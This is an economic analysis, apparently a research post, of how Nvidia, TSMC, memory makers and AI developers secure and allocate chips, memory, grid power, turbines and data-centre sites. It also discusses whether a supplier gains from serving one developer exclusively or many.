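| SPIL | Optical engines | 15 times the capacity in Taiwan, then double that | Undisclosed | Mid-2027, then end of 2028 |

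Optical engines turn electrical signals into light so accelerators can exchange data over glass fibre. The three substrate deals together should raise capacity to about 2.5 times its present level within three years. Nvidia also expects its total testing capacity to double between 2026 and 2027.

These deals extended earlier ones. In July, Nvidia signed a multi-year, $1.5 billion agreement with Amkor, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026). The deal included a prepayment towards more packaging capacity in the United States, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*. In November, Nvidia announced that another substrate maker, Kinsus, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level, with the increase due in the third quarter of 2028.

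*Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes the October deals as reserving capacity at nearly every stage through 2028. Whether this harms other chip designers depends on what the suppliers would have built without Nvidia's money. Suppose a substrate maker can produce 100 units and sells half of them to Nvidia's rivals, and Nvidia pays for a new factory that produces another 100 for Nvidia alone. The rivals still get their 50. But if the supplier would have built part of that factory anyway and sold the rivals 20 units from it, the deal leaves them with 50 units instead of 70.

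Most of the October money pays for new capacity, so it probably does little immediate harm to rivals. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is a partial exception because it is giving Nvidia extra output from existing plants, which other customers might have bought. Nvidia is also co-investing in Samsung Electro-Mechanics production lines that will serve only Nvidia, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026). If Nvidia's sales fell, those lines might stand idle while another chip designer was short of substrates.

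### How TSMC divides its wafers

Wafers are harder to secure than substrates because TSMC makes most of the advanced accelerators and doesn't sell its capacity to the highest bidder. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has for years described its prices as "strategic, not opportunistic". In the spring of 2026, Dylan Patel said TSMC wasn't raising prices even though memory makers were. A company that charges less than buyers would pay has to ration its output by some rule other than price.

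According to Dylan Patel, TSMC compares its own demand forecast with what customers say they need. It takes customers more seriously if they place orders they can't cancel or return, and perhaps pay a deposit. It then asks other suppliers whether those customers can get the remaining parts, such as circuit boards and memory. TSMC's annual reports also record customers' payments to reserve capacity.

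This last check favours companies that have already reserved a lot of capacity. Because Nvidia had secured memory, TSMC could expect Nvidia's wafers to become finished accelerators. A designer without memory contracts may get fewer wafers even if it offers more money, and with fewer wafers it has less reason to reserve memory.

Dylan Patel also thinks that TSMC favours products with steady demand. Amazon designs both a general-purpose processor, Graviton, and an AI chip, Trainium. He says TSMC is keener to make Graviton because it expects the market for ordinary processors to be more stable. Suppose TSMC has 100 wafers, and customers want 30 for ordinary processors and 120 for AI chips. If TSMC divided the wafers in proportion to orders, every customer would get 67% of its order. If it filled the processor orders first, 70 wafers would be left for AI chips, or 58% of the number ordered.

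Patel runs a firm that tracks orders throughout the industry, so he is well placed to see who gets what. He is inferring TSMC's reasons, but a foundry that fears a slump has good reason to prefer firm orders and steady products, and Wei told investors in January 2026 that he was nervous about TSMC's plan to invest more than $50 billion that year. Wei had spent months asking cloud companies, his customers' customers, for evidence that AI was improving their businesses.

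### How much of TSMC does each customer have?

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, though that length no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium 3 all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Dylan Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin equipment takes about 55,000 wafers made with this process, plus 6,000 made with the older 5-nanometre process. At that rate, the 17 gigawatts that Nvidia could supply in 2027 would need roughly 935,000 wafers made with the 3-nanometre process.

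Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take 60% of 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to figures Dwarkesh Patel quoted in his interviews. Nvidia would have more than 70% in 2027, leaving at most 16% for all other AI chips and 14% for phones and everything else.

By these estimates, Nvidia would have over 80% of the 3-nanometre wafers used for AI in 2027, but its 17 gigawatts are only about 57% of the roughly 30 gigawatts that all chipmakers could supply. Part of the difference may come from accelerators that use other processes, and from the ordinary processors and networking chips that Nvidia also makes at 3 nanometres. Neither estimate is precise, and the wafer forecasts date from the spring, before some of the largest orders for custom chips. Still, Nvidia's lead is large enough that it would rank first even if the estimates were fairly far off.

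Morgan Stanley forecast in mid-2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS advanced packaging capacity in 2026, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. More than half of Broadcom's share, or about 9% of the total, was for Google's TPUs. Google has ordered many more TPUs since then, so its share is probably higher now.

TSMC discloses only how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers, without naming them. In 2024, the largest accounted for 22% and the second-largest for 12%. Analysts generally take these to be Apple and Nvidia. By the spring of 2026, Nvidia had become the largest, according to Dylan Patel. A customer's share of TSMC's revenue is a poor guide to its share of capacity on the newest processes, because TSMC also makes chips on older processes for hundreds of other companies. Nvidia could have most of the 3-nanometre wafers and still contribute much less than half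 of TSMC's revenue.

### A relationship without a contract

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in April, "Nvidia and TSMC don't have a legal contract." He said the two companies had worked together for nearly 30 years and relied on "rough justice", in which each sometimes got the better deal.

This seems hard to reconcile with tens of billions of dollars in binding orders. Huang most likely meant that no overall agreement fixes prices and quantities for years ahead. A purchase order is a contract once the supplier accepts it, and Nvidia's annual reports describe orders it can't cancel and deposits it pays to secure capacity. Nvidia can therefore be legally bound to pay for the wafers it has ordered without any guarantee of how many it will get in 2029.

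Kress's agreements through the end of the decade may be mainly with other suppliers, so they don't contradict this. Memory accounted for most of the commitments in August, and the October deals covered substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. In November, Nvidia named TSMC among the partners with which it is expanding capacity, including wafer capacity, but that doesn't require a multiyear contract.

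If this reading is right, Nvidia has a weaker legal claim to wafers than to memory. TSMC could give Nvidia a smaller share of each new round of capacity without breaking a long-term promise. But it would be treating its largest customer badly, and Huang's account suggests that both companies value being able to rely on each other.

Nvidia's relationship with TSMC seemed to depend heavily on Huang, so his brief absence in November tested it. According to Kerravala, Kress told investors at the time that suppliers fully supported Nvidia and that TSMC's leaders had been at Nvidia's offices that week. But Huang soon returned, so TSMC had little time to change its plans even if it had wanted to.

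### Does TSMC deliberately balance its customers?

Dwarkesh Patel believed that Nvidia spreads its accelerators over many cloud companies so that none becomes too powerful, and he asked Dylan Patel why TSMC didn't do the same to Nvidia. Dylan Patel answered by describing firm orders, delays at competitors and TSMC's preference for stable markets. He gave no example of TSMC holding back a customer for growing too large.

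TSMC's allocation of its 3-nanometre capacity is also evidence against the idea that it deliberately balances supply among customers. Apple had the vast majority of that capacity in 2025, according to Dylan Patel. As Apple moves to the 2-nanometre process, Nvidia is taking over most of the 3-nanometre capacity Apple frees up. If TSMC limits any single customer's share of a process, the limit must be above 70%.

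TSMC's executives haven't announced such a limit. They say they don't discuss individual customers, and the company has promised since its founding never to compete with them by designing its own chips. Small designers can therefore expect TSMC not to copy their products, but the promise doesn't guarantee them a share of the wafers.

TSMC seems to balance its markets by keeping some capacity for ordinary processors despite the AI boom. This helps companies such as AMD and Amazon, which sell or use both ordinary processors and AI chips. But extra wafers for Graviton, Amazon's ordinary processor, don't help Amazon train a larger model, and Nvidia benefits too because it also makes ordinary processors.

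A supplier that wants many customers could still end up with one very large one. TSMC has to allocate capacity long before it knows which customers will succeed, and Nvidia offered to remove the risk of that capacity going unused. If TSMC had saved wafers for Google in 2025 and Google hadn't ordered them, expensive equipment would have sat idle.

### Was Google squeezed out?

Dylan Patel's account of Google shows how valuable an early order can be. He says orders for TPUs rose several times in six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, so suddenly that Google had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, which had seen its demand for compute growing quickly. It agreed to buy about a million TPUs before Google's leaders understood how valuable they would become.

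Demand for Google's own AI products then grew rapidly. Google asked TSMC for still more wafers, but TSMC said it had sold out and could perhaps find another 5–10% for 2026. Any larger increase would have to wait until 2027. Google had data centres ready but too few TPUs to fill them, Patel says, so it installed large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

Patel called this "the narrative I've spun myself" from data on wafer orders and data-centre contracts. The data can show when Google's orders rose and that Nvidia had ordered earlier, but they are weaker evidence of what Google's leaders were thinking or exactly what TSMC told them. Google's GPU purchases don't prove a TPU shortage, because many of its cloud customers want Nvidia's chips.

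Still, the main claim is plausible. Amazon had trouble too, and Patel says delays of a couple of quarters to some custom chips made TSMC more willing to give capacity to Nvidia. TSMC's reported answer to Google is also consistent with a policy of honouring existing orders, even when the late customer is one of the richest companies in the world.

This looks more like a difference in how early each company ordered than an attempt by Nvidia to shut Google out. Nvidia could sell every accelerator it made, so it didn't need to buy wafers just to keep them from Google. Google also caused part of its own shortage by selling TPUs to a competitor. According to Patel, people at DeepMind thought it was "insane" to sell so many.

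Google's wafer shortage seems to have been temporary. Google and Broadcom probably expected many more wafers when they promised Anthropic so many TPUs from 2027 onwards. Google therefore lost more than a year of faster TPU growth by ordering perhaps six months too late, but it wasn't shut out of the later, larger rounds of capacity.

### Memory goes to those who sign early and pay more

Unlike TSMC, the three memory makers have responded to the shortage by raising prices sharply. In the spring, Dylan Patel expected them to double or triple prices again while signing long-term contracts with their largest customers. Nvidia, already SK Hynix's largest customer, was then negotiating three-year deals with the memory makers.

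These contracts haven't protected Nvidia from higher prices. In August, Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would fall from 75% to about 71.5%, which means its costs per $100 of sales would rise 14%, from $25 to $28.50. If memory made up a third of the original $25 and nothing else changed, its price would have to rise by about 42% to explain the increase. Either Nvidia's contracts guarantee quantities more firmly than prices, or the cheaper long-term supply hasn't started yet.

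Memory makers also ration their supply. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its memory for 2026. Two months later, Micron said it had agreed prices and quantities for its entire 2026 output of HBM, and could meet only half to two-thirds of what several important customers wanted. It was also closing its consumer business to leave more memory for larger customers in faster-growing markets. Memory makers therefore supply HBM first to companies that sign a year or more ahead, and they take much of the capacity for it from makers of ordinary computers and phones.

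Nvidia also had an early start with the suppliers. Huang said he told Micron's leaders years ago how much memory AI would need, and that Micron invested because of this while others came later. Memory makers have to adapt HBM to each accelerator and test the two together before they can ship it in volume, so a designer with a new chip needs time as well as money, even if a maker has spare memory.

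In August, Nvidia said it was working with all three HBM makers to increase the capacity it needs. Neither Nvidia nor the makers have published how much HBM each customer gets, so Nvidia's exact share is unknown. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin equipment takes about 170,000 memory wafers. At that rate, Nvidia's 17 gigawatts would need about 2.9 million wafers in 2027, or roughly 240,000 a month. OpenAI's letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix target 900,000 a month, enough for more than 60 gigawatts a year. That is twice the estimated supply of AI equipment from all chipmakers in 2027, so the letters are very unlikely to be firm reservations.

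A rich developer could secure supply more easily from memory makers than from TSMC, because memory makers respond to higher prices. But it couldn't use the memory without wafers. Buying HBM alone could raise its rivals' costs, as in the example of a buyer that takes only the scarcest input, but it would leave the developer with expensive parts that it would have to resell.

### Designing chips or buying them

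A developer that buys Nvidia's accelerators benefits from the capacity Nvidia has reserved. It doesn't have to persuade TSMC that its forecast is realistic or find its own memory, and it can sign its contracts later than a chip designer can. In return, it pays Nvidia's margin and depends on how Nvidia allocates its accelerators. It also can't use Nvidia's wafers to shut out a rival unless Nvidia agrees to sell it the accelerators.

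A developer that designs its own chip has more control over the output, but it has to commit earlier and bears more of the risk. If its chip is late, it may still owe money for wafers, and TSMC may give it less capacity the next time. Working through Broadcom reduces the burden, because Broadcom has its own relationship with TSMC and supplies custom chips to several customers. But Google, OpenAI and Meta all order through Broadcom, so they may compete for its share of TSMC's output.

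On SemiAnalysis's figures, a leader that wanted 40% of all the AI chips TSMC makes at 3 nanometres in 2027 would need about 34% of the process's capacity. If it relied entirely on Nvidia, it would have to get nearly half of Nvidia's output. If it relied entirely on its own chip, it would need more than twice the 16% of capacity that all of Nvidia's competitors have between them. Even if it took all of that 16%, it would still have to buy about a quarter of Nvidia's output.

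Google is the frontier developer best placed to try to lock up supply, since it already has its own chip, a large order at TSMC and the money to pay in advance. Its chips also make it harder for Nvidia to hold Google back. But they don't let Google hold back its rivals while Nvidia has most of the wafers and is willing to sell those rivals chips.

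## Can electricity and building sites be tied up too?

Wafers and memory are useful only once the finished accelerators have a building and electricity. Nvidia began reserving those too in August 2026. It said in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that it would secure land, power and buildings with the same discipline it had applied to chips and memory.

### What a site needs and how long it takes

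| Requirement | Rough wait | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Months | Buying an old industrial site |
| Grid connection | A year or two if nearby lines have room, often five or more if they don't | Using lines that once served a factory or power station |
| Large gas turbines for on-site power | Five to six years for a new order | Taking over someone else's order |
| Large transformers | About two and a half years in mid-2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie | Ordering before choosing a site |
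| Building and cooling | One to two years | Converting a factory, or shipping in finished modules |

Most of this work can happen at the same time, so the opening date depends on the longest wait, which is usually for electricity. In 2024, xAI got the first part of Colossus 1 running in about four months because it started with an empty appliance factory and used gas generators while it waited for more grid power.

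A site also needs more electricity than its chips use. Dylan Patel adds 20–30% for cooling and for losses in transmission and conversion. The site needs spare generating capacity on top of that, because power plants sometimes stop for maintenance.

### How a place in the queue becomes an advantage

Utilities have traditionally handled requests for power in the order they arrive. Suppose a substation has room for another 1,000 megawatts. One developer applies for 800 and gets a cheap, quick connection. A month later, a second developer applies for 500. Only 200 are left, so it has to wait years for a new line and may have to help pay for it. The first developer keeps its place even if it has no customers or financing and the second has both.

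Applying for a grid connection costs very little compared with building a data centre, so developers often apply in several places and build in one. By late 2025, large users in Texas had asked for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the highest demand the state's grid had ever met. Proposed power plants also queue to connect, and most drop out. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about 13% of the generating capacity that applied to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

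Some states now make applicants pay for what they reserve. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved rules for new data centres that connect to AEP Ohio, the main utility in the south of the state. A large data centre must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it asked for, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. It must also prove it can afford this, and it owes a fee if it cancels. A Texas law from the same year requires large users to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the land, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

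After Ohio's rules took effect, requests to AEP Ohio for power fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Some projects may have moved to other states, but many applicants seem to have wanted the power only while holding a place in the queue was nearly free.

These rules work better against speculators than against a rich developer trying to block its rivals. Suppose the grid charge is $10 a month per kilowatt (an invented figure), and a company reserves 1,000 megawatts but uses only 200. It has to pay for 850, so the 650 it pays for but doesn't use cost it $78 million a year. A landowner with no tenant can't afford that for long. But Dylan Patel estimates that compute rents for $10 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the compute a rival could have run on the 800 unused megawatts would rent for $8 billion a year, about 100 times the charge. A rule that took capacity back from projects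 that missed their construction dates would be a bigger obstacle for such a developer, because it would have to build on the site to keep the capacity.

### The queue for gas turbines

Developers can avoid much of the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually from gas. But the makers of large turbines have long queues too. GE Vernova had 62 gigawatts of orders and reserved production slots in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). By July 2026 it had 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Jaffe (2026) puts the backlogs of the other two big makers at 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts for Mitsubishi's largest models.

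GE Vernova was aiming to make 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its backlog would take almost six years to fill. In October 2025, its chief executive, Scott Strazik, didn't yet see a reason to expand beyond that target, according to Utility Dive. Like TSMC, turbine makers have been cautious about building factories for a boom that may end.

A place in this queue can be worth a lot. Dylan Patel says people who saw the shortage coming bought turbine slots between 2023 and 2025 and now charge heavily for them. Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. In September 2026, Anthropic paid $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, according to 虎嗅网's *违约与天价大单齐飞* (2026), a Chinese article that cites the Financial Times. The seller, OnePWR, had ordered them from Caterpillar two years earlier but couldn't raise the money to complete the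 purchase. By taking over the order, Anthropic got the old price and delivery within two years.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made a much larger bet and lost money on it. By early 2026 it had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of generating equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*, which describes this as cornering a huge portion of the world's turbine production. The reservation equaled about a fifth of what manufacturers can make in a year (60–70 gigawatts), or 6% of the three big makers' combined backlog. That is a lot for one buyer, but it left most of the supply to others.

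In November, SoftBank reported a $3.73 billion loss on this equipment because its plans had changed. About $2.85 billion of that was advances it couldn't get back, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). The loss is about $290 million per gigawatt when spread over 13 gigawatts, and more per cancelled gigawatt if SoftBank kept some of the reservations, as seems likely. Even so, it is small next to the $60 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. A developer might well reserve more power equipment than it expects to need as insurance, and unintentionally lengthen the queue for everyone else.

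### Who is shut out at Portsmouth?

The largest attempt to tie up a single site is at the PORTS-Pike campus, on and around the grounds of a closed uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. OpenAI has signed 17 leases there for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, though the developer, SB Energy, has no data centres in operation yet (TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*). The leases run for 20 years. SB Energy is a SoftBank company that started out in renewable energy and, according to Latitude Media, turned to AI infrastructure only in 2025.

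OpenAI's credit wasn't strong enough to support a project of this size by itself, so Nvidia is guaranteeing part of it. The guarantee originally had a different structure, but by August it covered a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. If OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying, Nvidia would cover specified parts of the rent and power bills and part of any fall in the site's value, up to a total of $105 billion. The guarantee takes effect building by building between 2028 and 2030 and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

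In return, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would be the only supplier of AI systems on the campus. It expects $150–200 billion of revenue each time OpenAI fills the first phase with a new generation of equipment, which could happen several times in 20 years. Nvidia also has an option on the remaining 3.75 gigawatts, but it counts that capacity towards OpenAI's Nvidia purchases only if it takes up the option, so other chips may still be installed there.

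Other chipmakers, such as AMD and Broadcom, are the most clearly shut out. OpenAI also gives up the option of installing its own Jalapeño chip in the first phase, and it will need other sites for the chips it has ordered from AMD and Broadcom.

As with any lease, OpenAI's rivals can't use the campus while OpenAI rents it, but nothing in the announced terms stops Anthropic or Google from building elsewhere. OpenAI describes its partnership with SB Energy as non-exclusive, so SB Energy can work for other developers. Nvidia says that if OpenAI left, another customer could take over the capacity, including another AI developer, provided it used Nvidia's systems. The arrangement therefore reserves the site for Nvidia's chips more firmly than it keeps out OpenAI's rivals.

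The first phase's 4.25 gigawatts are also only about 3.5% of the 120 gigawatts the world would add from 2027 to 2030 if supply stayed flat.

Most of the generating capacity hasn't been built yet either. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Route 23, Ohio*, checked the campus's filings and satellite images in November and found cleared land but no foundations. SB Energy plans about 9.2 gigawatts of new gas plants, funded under an investment agreement between the United States and Japan, but it has no agreement with either government on funding or building them. One 1.77-gigawatt plant has hearings before Ohio's siting board in December and January. By mid-November, nobody had applied to build a planned 5-gigawatt plant or the gas pipeline. SB Energy also needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which it applied for in May.

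The power plants alone will cost about $33 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, and SB Energy and SoftBank have promised at least $4.2 billion for the grid. *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) describes a six-year construction project. If SB Energy misses certain milestones, OpenAI can end its leases.

So far, the deal has taken little electricity away from anyone else. It mainly ties up the old plant's transmission lines, which have spare capacity partly because the plant closed. A rival can build a gas plant in another county, but it would struggle to find other large power lines with so much unused capacity.

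### Is electricity the real limit?

Huang has said that energy takes longer to expand than chip production. The waiting times support this for large new power plants. A turbine reserved today would arrive in 2031, while most of the suppliers Nvidia signed in October expect their new capacity to be ready by the end of 2028.

Dylan Patel thinks the United States will find enough power anyway, because developers don't have to use the large, efficient turbines that only three companies make. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, with hundreds of gigawatts of data-centre orders between them. Developers can also use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He expects about half of the data-centre capacity added by the end of the decade to generate its own power instead of drawing on the grid.

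He also thinks the existing grid has spare capacity. Utilities build enough for the hottest few days of the year, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. He estimates that data centres could use another 20% of the US grid, or about 200 gigawatts, if batteries or backup plants covered those peaks. He admits that getting regulators to allow this would not be easy.

The argument depends on electricity being a small share of a data centre's cost. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Dylan Patel says developers could pay as much as $3,500 for an alternative. If a gigawatt of computing needs 1.25 gigawatts of generation, the alternative adds $2.5 billion, or about 4% of a $60 billion data centre. If the data centre rents for $10 billion a year, the more expensive equipment is worth buying when it opens the site more than three months sooner.

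Some obstacles are harder to remove with money. Dylan Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint", and Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas had needed about 5,000 workers. SoftBank's cancellations showed that ordering generators doesn't guarantee a power plant. Local opposition is also growing. EconoTimes cites Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys in which the share of registered US voters opposed to nearby data centres rose from 49% in March 2026 to 61% in the summer.

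Huang and Dylan Patel are partly talking about different things. Huang is right that a developer starting today will probably wait longer for a large new site with efficient power than for chips. Patel is probably right that the country as a whole can add power, at a higher price, about as fast as chipmakers can supply chips to use it. In 2026, there is more evidence of a shortage of chips than of power. Nvidia says supply is limiting its sales, and Google reportedly had data centres ready without enough TPUs to fill them.

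### Cornering a county or a country

A developer could tie up power in one place by taking the last spare capacity at a substation or buying the only large site beside a gas pipeline. Alcoa's power agreements worked this way, but an aluminium maker had to go where electricity was cheap. An AI developer can pay much more for power and can train a model almost anywhere with a good data connection. A developer that loses a site in Ohio to a rival can look in Texas or Wyoming.

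Cornering electricity across the United States looks close to impossible. Utilities and other buyers around the world already hold most of the slots for large turbines until 2031, so a developer would have to buy them out one by one. It would also have to buy up engines, fuel cells and batteries, and the spare capacity of hundreds of utilities. Even if it got every large turbine, rivals that switched to the alternatives would pay only about 4% more for a data centre, below the 5% threshold Krattenmaker and Salop suggested.

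A leading developer would find it even harder to tie up electricity and building sites in other countries. Colette Kress said in August that governments give land and power to regional cloud companies in ways they never would to a foreign hyperscaler (Nvidia).

The largest sites are the easiest to tie up, because few places can supply several gigawatts before 2029. A developer that wants to train one enormous model may need many chips close together. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote in late November that rents were rising for large, connected blocks of compute and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs. SpaceX rents out large blocks, so Musk has an interest in saying this. If he is right, a developer that reserved several of the best sites could delay a rival's biggest training runs by a year or two, even if plenty of electricity remained elsewhere in the country.

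## Why would a chip supplier prefer many customers to one?

A developer can lock up chips only if the supplier agrees. Nvidia and TSMC are each nearly the sole supplier of what they make, so either could choose to serve one developer ahead of all the others. Economists have found several reasons why such a supplier would prefer many customers, and one reason why it might prefer a single customer.

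### When a large customer can force the price down

The economist Roman Inderst describes a negotiation as dividing the "net surplus", which is the gain from a deal minus what each side could get without it. Suppose a batch of accelerators costs 25 to make and is worth 100 to a developer, so a deal creates a gain of 75. If neither side has an alternative and they split the gain equally, the price is 62.5. If the developer could instead earn 30 with another company's chips, only 45 is left to divide. The developer gets 30 plus half of the 45, so the price drops to 47.5.

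Size alone may not win a customer a discount. Ellison and Snyder, in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, compared the prices that American drugstores and hospitals paid for antibiotics. Large drugstores got a modest discount on antibiotics with competing suppliers and none on those with a single supplier. Hospitals paid much less than drugstores, and Ellison and Snyder attribute this to hospitals' greater ability to make suppliers compete. A developer that can run its models only on Nvidia's chips is like a large drugstore buying an antibiotic with a single supplier.

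A supplier that depends on one customer is also vulnerable after it has spent money on capacity. Suppose 20 of the 25 goes on a factory before the two sides agree on a price. The supplier can't get the 20 back, so the customer can bargain as if the batch cost only 5 to make. An equal split then gives a price of 52.5 instead of 62.5. Rey and Tirole (2006) list this danger in *A Primer on Foreclosure* among the reasons for a monopolist not to favour one buyer. A long contract signed before construction reduces the risk, but having several customers gives a supplier some protection even without such a contract.

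### Keeping customers from designing their own chips

A large developer can design its own chip instead of buying from a supplier. The design costs about the same however many chips the developer makes, so it pays off only for large buyers. Suppose the design costs $1 billion and saves $5,000 per chip. A company that needs 100,000 chips would save only $500 million and lose money. One that needs a million would save $5 billion and come out $4 billion ahead. It could also demand a discount of up to $4,000 a chip from its current supplier by threatening to leave. Ten customers that buy 100,000 chips each are therefore safer for the supplier than one that buys a million.

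Customers may also leave because they expect the supplier to favour somebody else. Rey and Tirole use this to explain why AT&T decided in 1995 to separate from its equipment business. Regional telephone companies were major buyers of the equipment and were about to compete with AT&T. They might have switched to other manufacturers for fear that the equipment business would put AT&T first. Similarly, a chipmaker that promised its best chips to one developer would give the others a reason to invest in custom chips.

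But holding back the largest customers could have the same effect. A hyperscaler that can't get enough GPUs has more reason to order its own chips, and each chip it designs may take sales from the supplier for years. To slow the move to custom chips, a supplier would do better to sell large customers much of what they want while helping smaller ones to grow.

### What happens if a customer fails

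Chip suppliers have to order inputs long before customers pay. Suppose a supplier spends 25 on inputs and will make 100 in sales if no customer fails, and each customer has a 10% chance of failing. With one customer, the supplier usually earns 75 but has a 10% chance of losing the 25. With ten equal customers that fail independently, it loses a tenth of its sales on average. The average profit is 65 either way, but with ten customers a loss is extremely unlikely.

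AI companies' failures would be correlated, because they rely on many of the same investors and on continued demand for AI. Having ten AI developers as customers protects a supplier if one of them makes poor models, but not if the whole industry shrinks. Customers outside the AI industry, such as governments and manufacturers, would protect it better.

Nvidia's sales are fairly concentrated. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). A direct customer can be a server maker that supplies several cloud companies, so these figures don't show how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on any one developer.

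### Why these motives matter more after the shortage

During a shortage, a supplier can sell the same chips to somebody else. If other buyers in the bargaining example would pay 90 for the batch, the supplier could earn 65 without the developer. That leaves only 10 for the two to divide, and the price rises to 95. The supplier also loses little if a customer fails. On the August figures, Nvidia could fill about 85% of its orders, so it would still sell everything if a customer that placed 15% of them disappeared.

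Relying on a few customers is riskier for a supplier once supply catches up, but it has to support other customers while chips are still scarce. A neocloud that gets no chips in 2027 is unlikely to be a large customer in 2030. Selling to it during the shortage costs the supplier little, because the supplier gets much the same price from any buyer. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* similarly argues that Nvidia has good reason to invest in neoclouds and AI companies because some of its largest customers may cut back.

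### Why a supplier might prefer one customer after all

Hart and Tirole (1990) showed that a monopolist can earn less when it sells to customers that compete with one another, and Rey and Tirole work through the argument. Suppose chips cost nothing to make, each chip produces one unit of an AI service, and the price of the service is 100 minus the number of units on sale. Suppose also that the supplier has all the bargaining power, so it can charge developers everything they expect to earn.

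With one developer, the supplier sells 50 chips. The service sells for 50 a unit and the supplier earns 2,500. With two developers, the supplier would like to sell 25 chips to each for 1,250. But once the second developer has signed, the supplier can privately sell the first one 37.5 chips. The price of the service falls to 37.5, and the first developer takes in 1,406 instead of 1,250, so the supplier can charge it more. The second developer's chips now bring in only 938.

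The second developer can foresee this, so it refuses to pay 1,250. Each developer ends up with 33.3 chips, and the supplier earns 2,222. The problem gets worse with more developers.

| Competing developers | Chips sold | Price of the service | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1,389 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 826 |

An exclusive contract solves the supplier's problem. If it promises to sell to nobody else, the one remaining developer will pay the full 2,500.

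Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. Rey and Tirole describe an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which participants played a supplier and two customers. Output was often higher and profit lower when the supplier's offers were secret than when they were public. But customers kept a larger share of the profit than the theory predicts.

### What decides between many customers and one

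A shortage removes the supplier's temptation to sell too much. If only 50 chips exist and everybody knows it, the supplier can't privately sell extra chips to one developer at another's expense, so it can earn 2,500 with ten developers as easily as with one. Rey and Tirole note that a monopolist therefore benefits from a visible limit on its capacity. Chips are scarce in 2026, so suppliers have little need for exclusivity. This reason for exclusivity matters more when chips are plentiful, as do most of the reasons for wanting many customers.

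Exclusivity is more attractive to a supplier when contracts are secret, as most AI supply contracts are. If developers could see one another's contracts, the supplier could sell 25 chips to each of two developers and earn the full 2,500. It could also earn the full amount by offering everyone the same terms, since no developer would then have to worry about a rival getting a better deal. Rey and Tirole warn that a law requiring equal terms can therefore raise prices for consumers.

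How closely the customers compete also matters. If two companies sell to entirely separate markets, each like the one in the example, the supplier earns 5,000 by serving both and only 2,500 by serving one. Frontier developers compete closely for many of the same customers, but much of the world's AI compute is used for other work. A supplier that signed an exclusive contract with one developer would lose chip sales for that other work. It could try to exclude only the other frontier developers, but then it would have to stop cloud companies from renting chips to them.

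Competing chipmakers reduce the gain from exclusivity, because a developer that the supplier turns away can buy elsewhere. Rey and Tirole give formulas for a case with two developers and a second supplier whose chips cost more to make. For the example above, these formulas give the following profits for the main supplier.

| Cost of the rival's chip | Profit from serving both developers | Profit from an exclusive contract | Gain from exclusivity |
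|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,083 | 2,500 | 20% |
| 30 | 1,550 | 1,700 | 10% |
| 10 | 617 | 633 | 3% |

Exclusivity still pays in this example, but Rey and Tirole point out that under other conditions the supplier can earn more by serving both developers when the rival supplier's chips are nearly as good. The better Google's TPUs and AMD's chips become, the less Nvidia would gain by committing to one developer.

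The theory's most doubtful assumption, when applied to AI, is that the supplier keeps all the profit. A sole customer would have a strong bargaining position. If that customer kept half of the 2,500 profit, the supplier would get 1,250. With two customers, the supplier would earn more than that if it kept more than about 56% of the 2,222 profit. It could probably do so, because each customer would know that the other was ready to take its chips.

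Nvidia seems to have more reason to want many customers than one. Frontier developers are only part of its market, competing chips are improving, and a single buyer would be hard to bargain with.

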